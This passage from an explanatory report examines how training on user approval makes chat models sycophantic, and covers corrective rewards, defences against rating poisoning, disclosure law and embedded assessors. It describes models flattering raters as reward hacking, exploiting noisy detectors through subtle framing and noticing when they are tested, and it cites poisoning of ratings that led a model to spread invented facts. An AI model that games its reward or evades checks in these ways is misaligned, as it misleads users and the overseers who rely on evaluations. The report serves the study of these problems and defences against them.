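Here k is the strength of training, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(k·r) for agreeing and correcting answers. In the earlier example, training at k = 4 raised agreement from 20% to 65%. For that case the formula gives a penalty of 0.5, which cancels the agreeing answers' advantage and keeps agreement at 20%.

The correct penalty depends on the strength of training. In the earlier example where a few agreeing answers scored far above the rest, it is 0 at k = 0.1, 0.17 at k = 1 and 1.75 at k = 4. If a company chose the penalty in a small trial and then trained harder, the penalty would be too low.

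The penalty lowers the reward for every agreeing answer to a given prompt by the same amount, so it controls how often the model agrees but not how flattering its agreement is. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, the trained model can still do so, and training will favour the most flattering of those answers. The method also needs a detector to identify when the user is wrong and when an answer endorses the error. Shapira and colleagues warn that such detectors are noisy and that the model may learn to exploit their mistakes, for example through subtle framing that the detector classifies as neutral.

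They did not test the exact correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward and choosing the best of several answers. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a training reward for GPT-5, which flattered live users much less than its predecessor. But the two models differed in many other ways, so the reward may explain only part of the drop.

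A company can also limit the damage by giving approval less weight in training. In the earlier example, where raters preferred agreement 60% of the time, training at k = 4 raised agreement from 20% to 56%, while k = 2 would raise it to only 36%. But a useful habit with the same starting rate and advantage in the ratings would also reach only 36%. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights effectively limited over-optimisation, although even their moderate version said goodbye too readily.

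### Teaching a reward model to ignore flattery

Developers can correct the reward model itself instead of adding a penalty later. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* with extra training examples. They took pairs of answers in which neither was flattering, had GPT-4o add flattery to the one raters had rejected, and trained the reward model to still score the other higher. They did the same for length, lists, jargon and vagueness.

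On 100 pairs for each trait, the reward models' average disagreement with the majority choice of three people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test, hardly changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness and jargon, but for sycophancy it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

Even before the correction, the reward models preferred flattering answers less often than people did, so training them to prefer flattery even less moved them further from human choices. If the concern is that people reward flattery too readily, agreement with people is the wrong way to judge a correction for it. A better test would include flattering answers with known errors and check whether the reward model prefers the accurate alternative.

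In the same study, three commercial language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o, chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. Newer models may do better, but a company that uses a judge to filter out flattery should first check how often that judge chooses flattering answers.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) changes the training objective instead of the data. While the reward model learns from pairs of answers, a small second network uses the reward model's internal representations to predict which answer has the unwanted trait. Training penalises the reward model when the prediction is correct, so the model learns to score answers without relying on that trait.

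For the flattery test, the researchers put "Yes, you are right." at the start of some answers in the training data, usually the preferred ones. They added the phrase to the worse answers in a test set and counted how often each reward model still chose the better one. In the hardest setting, where 80% of the training data was contaminated, an ordinary reward model was right 79.7% of the time and the corrected one 86.2%. The correction didn't reduce accuracy on unaltered answers. With 40% contamination, it raised accuracy from 82.6% to 88.6%, but only to 84.4% when the researchers also corrected for length.

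A single fixed phrase is much easier to detect than praise that users have come to expect over months. The method also requires every pair to be labeled for the unwanted trait, so somebody has to know what to look for. A reward model that ignores agreement altogether also can't use it as a sign of accuracy when the user is right. Shapira and colleagues' penalty avoids this problem because it applies only when the user is wrong.

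The same paper compares the corrected objective with deleting the biased examples. The researchers added false examples, about 2% of the dataset, which taught a reward model to prefer bold text and lists. Deleting these examples reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 49%, where 50% is neutral, but scores on the four parts of RewardBench fell by between 3.7 and 7.6 points. The corrected objective came almost as close to neutral and beat the ordinary reward model on three of the four parts. The drop in scores after deletion is surprisingly large for so few examples, so the experiment is worth repeating before concluding that deletion usually lowers scores this much.

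Simple penalties can also hurt a model's performance. In the paper's tests on length, deducting a small amount per token from the reward lowered a model's average on nine benchmarks from 62.8 before training to 61.4, and its score on school mathematics problems from 83.9 to 76.0. Training with the corrected reward model raised the average to 66.2.

### Rewards that need no approval

For questions with a definite answer, a company may not need users' approval at all. In Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, the reward comes from comparing a model's answers with one another. The model answers the same true-or-false question many times while a user presses a view on it. Each time, it also predicts what share of the other answers will be "true". The method, an adaptation of a survey technique called the Bayesian Truth Serum, rewards accurate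 predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than predicted:

reward for an answer = log(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose the user insists that a false claim is true. If 60% of the answers are "false" but the typical prediction was 45%, each "false" scores log(0.60 / 0.45) = 0.29 and each "true" scores log(0.40 / 0.55) = −0.32. Training then favours "false" because it was given more often under the user's pressure than the model predicted.

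After training that used no correct answers or human preferences, the share of answers that flipped under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. This training used considerably more computing than the three alternatives tested, all of which need correct answers. One alternative was SMART, the method in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), which trains a model on reasoning that leads to truthful answers. That paper reports gains in truthfulness of 31.9% to 46.4% over a sycophantic baseline. Merely asking models to reason step by step often made them more sycophantic.

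These methods protect the answers a model already tends to give or those its trainers can check. If a model is confidently wrong, comparing its answers with one another won't reveal the mistake. A true-or-false reward also can't measure whether a letter of condolence has the right tone, and companies want users' opinions for questions of that kind.

### Ratings meant to manipulate the model

Some contaminated feedback comes from people who want to change the model. *LLM Hypnosis* showed that one ordinary user's ratings could lead a model to repeat invented facts, write less secure code or spread false financial news. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites PoisonBench, a benchmark in which the effect of poisoning grew with the logarithm of the share of poisoned data. On such a curve, raising the share from 1% to 2% adds as much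 to the effect as raising it from 2% to 4%, so removing half of the bad ratings may leave most of the effect.

One defence is to limit how many ratings count from each account. Suppose 1,000 honest users each rate an answer that contains a false claim, and 300 of them approve. A hostile user then adds 500 approvals from one account, which raises the approval rate from 30% to 53%. If the company counts at most five ratings per account, the rate stays at about 30%. The limit does little harm to training, since it affects only very active raters, and WildReward learned more from many users' feedback than from the same amount from a few users.

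A hundred hostile accounts with five approvals each would bring the rate back to 53%. To catch them, the company can look for accounts that rate the same answers in the same way. If honest users approve of each of five answers 30% of the time, independently, only about 2 in 1,000 would approve of all five, so a hundred accounts that did would stand out. Real users are less independent, though. A class working on the same assignment may rate similar answers within the same hour, so the company should investigate matching accounts before deleting their ratings.

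Both defences require the company to know which ratings came from the same account. If it removes that link for privacy, it has to apply the limit and run the check beforehand.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) takes a more formal approach, aiming to certify how robust a learning system is to an attacker who adapts during training. It applies this to helpfulness ratings, but with a reward model that adds up weighted features of the text, which is far simpler than the reward models in chat products. For now, companies can protect themselves more easily by not treating approval as evidence that a factual claim is true.

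### Approval as a warning sign

In April 2025, OpenAI used thumbs ratings both as a reward in training and as one of the measures in its A/B tests. If it had used them only in the tests, the model could not have learned to flatter from them. The ratings would still have been useful for finding problems, because a thumbs-down often means something has gone wrong. OpenAI later used complaints for testing in this way, when it ran tests on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

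Han and colleagues would block releases that do worse on hearts, but they add that helpfulness, accuracy and safety need separate checks because the heart score alone mostly captures a positive tone. An automatic block could also keep a bad habit in place. Suppose Meta had released its aggressive version and then built a successor as restrained as the baseline. Hearts would fall by 22%, and the rule would block the better model.

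Choosing the most popular candidate model has the opposite problem, because it can favour the most flattering one even if the ratings never enter the training data. It is safer to investigate large changes in popularity in either direction and use other tests to choose which model to release.

A company that stops using approval as a reward loses information, because users know things about their own needs that annotators and automated judges don't. Verifiable complaints, such as a failed booking or a program that crashes, are the easiest feedback to keep as training data, since the company can reward the repair instead of the user's reaction to it. Praise for personal advice is much harder to verify, and it is also the praise most likely to result from flattery.

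## What can people outside the company check?

If a company announced that it had stopped training on praise for personal advice, nobody outside could easily confirm it. Outsiders can read what the company publishes about its data, and they can test the finished model. To learn more, they need an authority that can demand documents, or a company willing to let assessors in.

### What the companies disclose

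Companies have different rules for training on consumers' conversations. OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, while Anthropic uses Claude conversations if the user allows it. Google's use of Gemini conversations depends on a setting called Keep Activity, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Naidu (2025) explains in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Meta collects prompts, answers and feedback and uses them to develop its AI.

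| Company | Trains on consumers' chats | What it can use after a rating | How long it keeps rated conversations | Reactions it has said it rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unless the user opts out | The whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Its training policy gives no period | Thumbs ratings, in the April 2025 update |
| Anthropic | If the user allows it | The whole conversation | 5 years | Its data policies name none |
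| Google | While Keep Activity is on | With the setting off, the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats | Up to 3 years, once reviewed | Its privacy notice names none |
| Meta | Yes | The feedback and the chat | No fixed period | Hearts, in its 2025 experiment |

Someone who has turned off Keep Activity can therefore partly undo that choice with a single tap, because sending feedback also gives Google the previous day's chats, including uploaded files. People who have opted out supply training data only when they rate something, which adds another selection effect because the company sees mainly the conversations they felt strongly about.

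Meta offers less choice. PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that Meta's users could not opt out of AI training. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) says that people in the European Union can object to the use of their public posts. It also announced that Meta would train on their conversations with Meta AI.

Later audits are harder because companies can keep rated conversations longer than unrated ones. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a Claude conversation from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes it, but keeps data associated with a rating for five years. Google normally deletes Gemini activity after 18 months but can keep reviewed feedback for three years. An auditor who arrived two years later might find a thumbs-up but not the unrated conversations that would show how unusual it was.

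Until people delete their accounts, Google also keeps information about how often they use Gemini. That is a rough measure of exposure, but Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the account, so an auditor couldn't match that feedback to usage afterwards.

None of these policies explains what a rating does in training. A company that "trains on feedback" might reward the model for answers users approve of, or it might use complaints to teach a safety filter. Anthropic's consumer terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, allow it to use feedback "however we choose". OpenAI's recent system cards are no more specific about rewards. Its disclosure of training data is thin in other ways too. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on openness, gives the company 0 on whether it names its main public datasets.

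### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, so a provider can't omit user data because it was used only in a late stage. In the section on user data, the provider states whether it trained on people's interactions with the model or with its other products, and describes those products in general terms.

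A company that fine-tuned a model on a few thousand support chats and one that trained a reward model on a hundred million thumbs ratings would both answer "yes".

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires somewhat more. Developers must publish a high-level summary of the datasets behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The summary must include the rough number of data points, whether they contain personal information, and the period in which the developer collected them. For labelled datasets, the developer must also describe the types of labels. On a natural reading, this would cover answers labelled "thumbs-up" or "thumbs-down", although a developer might try to satisfy the requirement with a phrase such as "human preference labels".

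Companies can describe user data very broadly. Meta's public description of its training data lists public and licensed data, public content from its products, and "information from people's interactions". The last category could include a typed question, a complaint or a heart.

Even a complete list of datasets would reveal little about the rewards. Meta's moderate and aggressive versions behaved differently although they learned from the same heart reactions, so their data summaries could have been identical. Neither law requires a company to publish how heavily it weighted a reward, how it labeled responses that received no feedback, or whether it also used approval to choose which model to release. The laws also don't require it to record what raters had used before.

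### Requests and orders from authorities

In December 2025, dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including the four in the table, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for safety tests before release and for independent audits that the auditors could publish without the company's approval. Ignoring the letter would not in itself break the law, but the attorneys general can sue under existing consumer protection laws.

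They also asked companies to notify users who had received harmful sycophantic answers. Georgetown Law had raised the same issue in July 2025 by asking how OpenAI had informed people who used the April update. To comply, a company would need to know which model each person had used and which answers were harmful. Some of this information would be in a provenance record.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can require companies to answer its questions. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they made money from engagement and how they tested for harm, particularly to children. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

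The FTC went further in 2026 by sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in October that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. In such an investigation, the agency could obtain reward weights or managers' messages about a release if it asked for them. But the documents go to the FTC, and the public may see them only if the agency publishes a report or brings a case.

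### Assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work on their premises, though no law required it. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has "employee-like access" and will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees use the company's equipment and internal tools, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

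In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The resources it offers include "training and evaluation data" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), which could in principle cover user ratings. But each assessor receives only what its own project needs, and none of the four projects is about user ratings.

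| Assessor | What it will examine | How user feedback might come up |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | It will see relevant training data, as evidence about subversion |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It can study answers from the run, including any that approval had shaped |
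| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A model that learns to flatter raters is an example of reward hacking |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using the models' internal workings | Its methods can trace a habit to preference data |

Goodfire's work is technically the closest to an audit of feedback, but it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the chosen run. If that run is mostly coding and mathematics, it may contain no user approval.

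*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for access by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts from earlier training. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides what to provide. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. If it asked how much weight thumbs ratings had in a released model, the public would learn something even if OpenAI refused to answer.

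The agreement also lets OpenAI request redactions of non-public information and bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment for the work. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

Critics consider the terms much too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. The Slack restriction matters for feedback in particular, because OpenAI staff reportedly discussed the April 2025 model's sycophancy in a Slack channel. An assessor under the new terms could have seen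 the favourable A/B tests but missed that discussion.

Apollo Research can interview approved employees, but it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can also disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges the lack of standards.

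Those standards could easily leave out user feedback when they arrive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that assessors begin with the monitoring of AI agents inside companies, security controls on those agents, and model alignment. Feedback might come under alignment, but assessors have concentrated on models that could escape control. The exercise in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had the same focus and examined risks from agents that the companies used internally.

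Prioritizing sabotage is reasonable, since an agent that sabotages its developer could do far more damage than one that praises a bad business plan. But flattery reaches many more people, and studying it requires different records. An assessor looking for sabotage has little reason to ask how long the people who gave ratings had used the product.

Apollo Research has proposed that companies give evaluators deeper access in stages, letting them first test intermediate versions of a model, then inspect the training data, and finally review the training process. In an audit of feedback, testing the intermediate versions could show when flattery began to increase. Evaluators would need the training data and scores to see whether user approval caused the increase, and records of decisions to learn why the company gave approval the weight it did.

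### Testing the finished model

Anyone with access to two versions of an assistant can compare how sycophantic they are. The tester asks both versions the same questions, once neutrally and once while insisting on a wrong answer. Georgetown Law lists two public datasets for such tests. If the older version agrees with the wrong answer on 20% of 1,000 questions and the newer one on 26%, the difference is six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 points.

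The test should also include users who are right. Otherwise a model that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score.

Outsiders have to test the product that people use. A chat app adds a system prompt and sometimes memories of earlier conversations, so the same model may behave differently when a researcher uses it through an API. Companies also retire old versions, so a tester who hasn't saved answers from those versions may have nothing to compare with the new ones.

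General tests will miss some behaviour, as they did the harmful advice aimed at 2% of simulated users. A tester can look for such targeting by creating accounts with different histories, such as one for a user who has often mentioned loneliness, and asking the assistant the same questions from each account. This works only if the tester guesses which cues trigger the behaviour. Models may also detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) discusses this and other limits on testing finished models.

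Even a good test measures only behaviour. A six-point rise in agreement could come from a reward based on users' thumbs ratings, new instructions to annotators, a friendlier system prompt or examples copied from an earlier model. A result showing no change is just as hard to interpret, because a company might have added a thumbs reward and a penalty for sycophancy that cancelled each other out. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days in April 2025, but the public learned about the thumbs reward from OpenAI.

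Outsiders can also study users without the company's help by running randomised trials like those of Kirk and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues. But even a trial that measured how exposure changes preferences could not show whether ratings from people with that kind of exposure had been used to train any commercial model.

### Why companies keep the data private

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some information could help malicious actors and some, including details of training, is commercially sensitive. Privacy is another reason to withhold user data. Removing a name doesn't always hide who is speaking, and people who sent a thumbs-up did not expect researchers to read the exchange.

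Privacy is a strong reason to withhold conversations, but a statement such as "thumbs ratings made up a tenth of the reward" reveals nothing about any user. The risk of manipulation is a somewhat better reason to keep that number secret, because an attacker could use it to estimate how many false ratings would be worth submitting. However, attackers can already learn from the companies' policies that ratings may enter training.

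Competition is a stronger reason for secrecy, because a reward recipe takes many expensive experiments to develop and a rival could copy it from a single page. But Meta published its weights for heart reactions, and OpenAI disclosed its use of thumbs ratings after its update went wrong, so companies can evidently reveal some of these details. They could also publish which reactions they reward and show the exact weights only to assessors.

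In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR choose their own research questions and gave each group aggregate findings from about 250,000 Claude conversations, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. A company could share findings about user ratings the same way. For example, a researcher could ask how often new and long-standing users approved of flattering answers, and receive a small table of results without seeing any conversations. The company would first have to label each rating with an exposure category. The researcher would also have to trust that the company had run the analysis correctly, unless an assessor inside the company could check.
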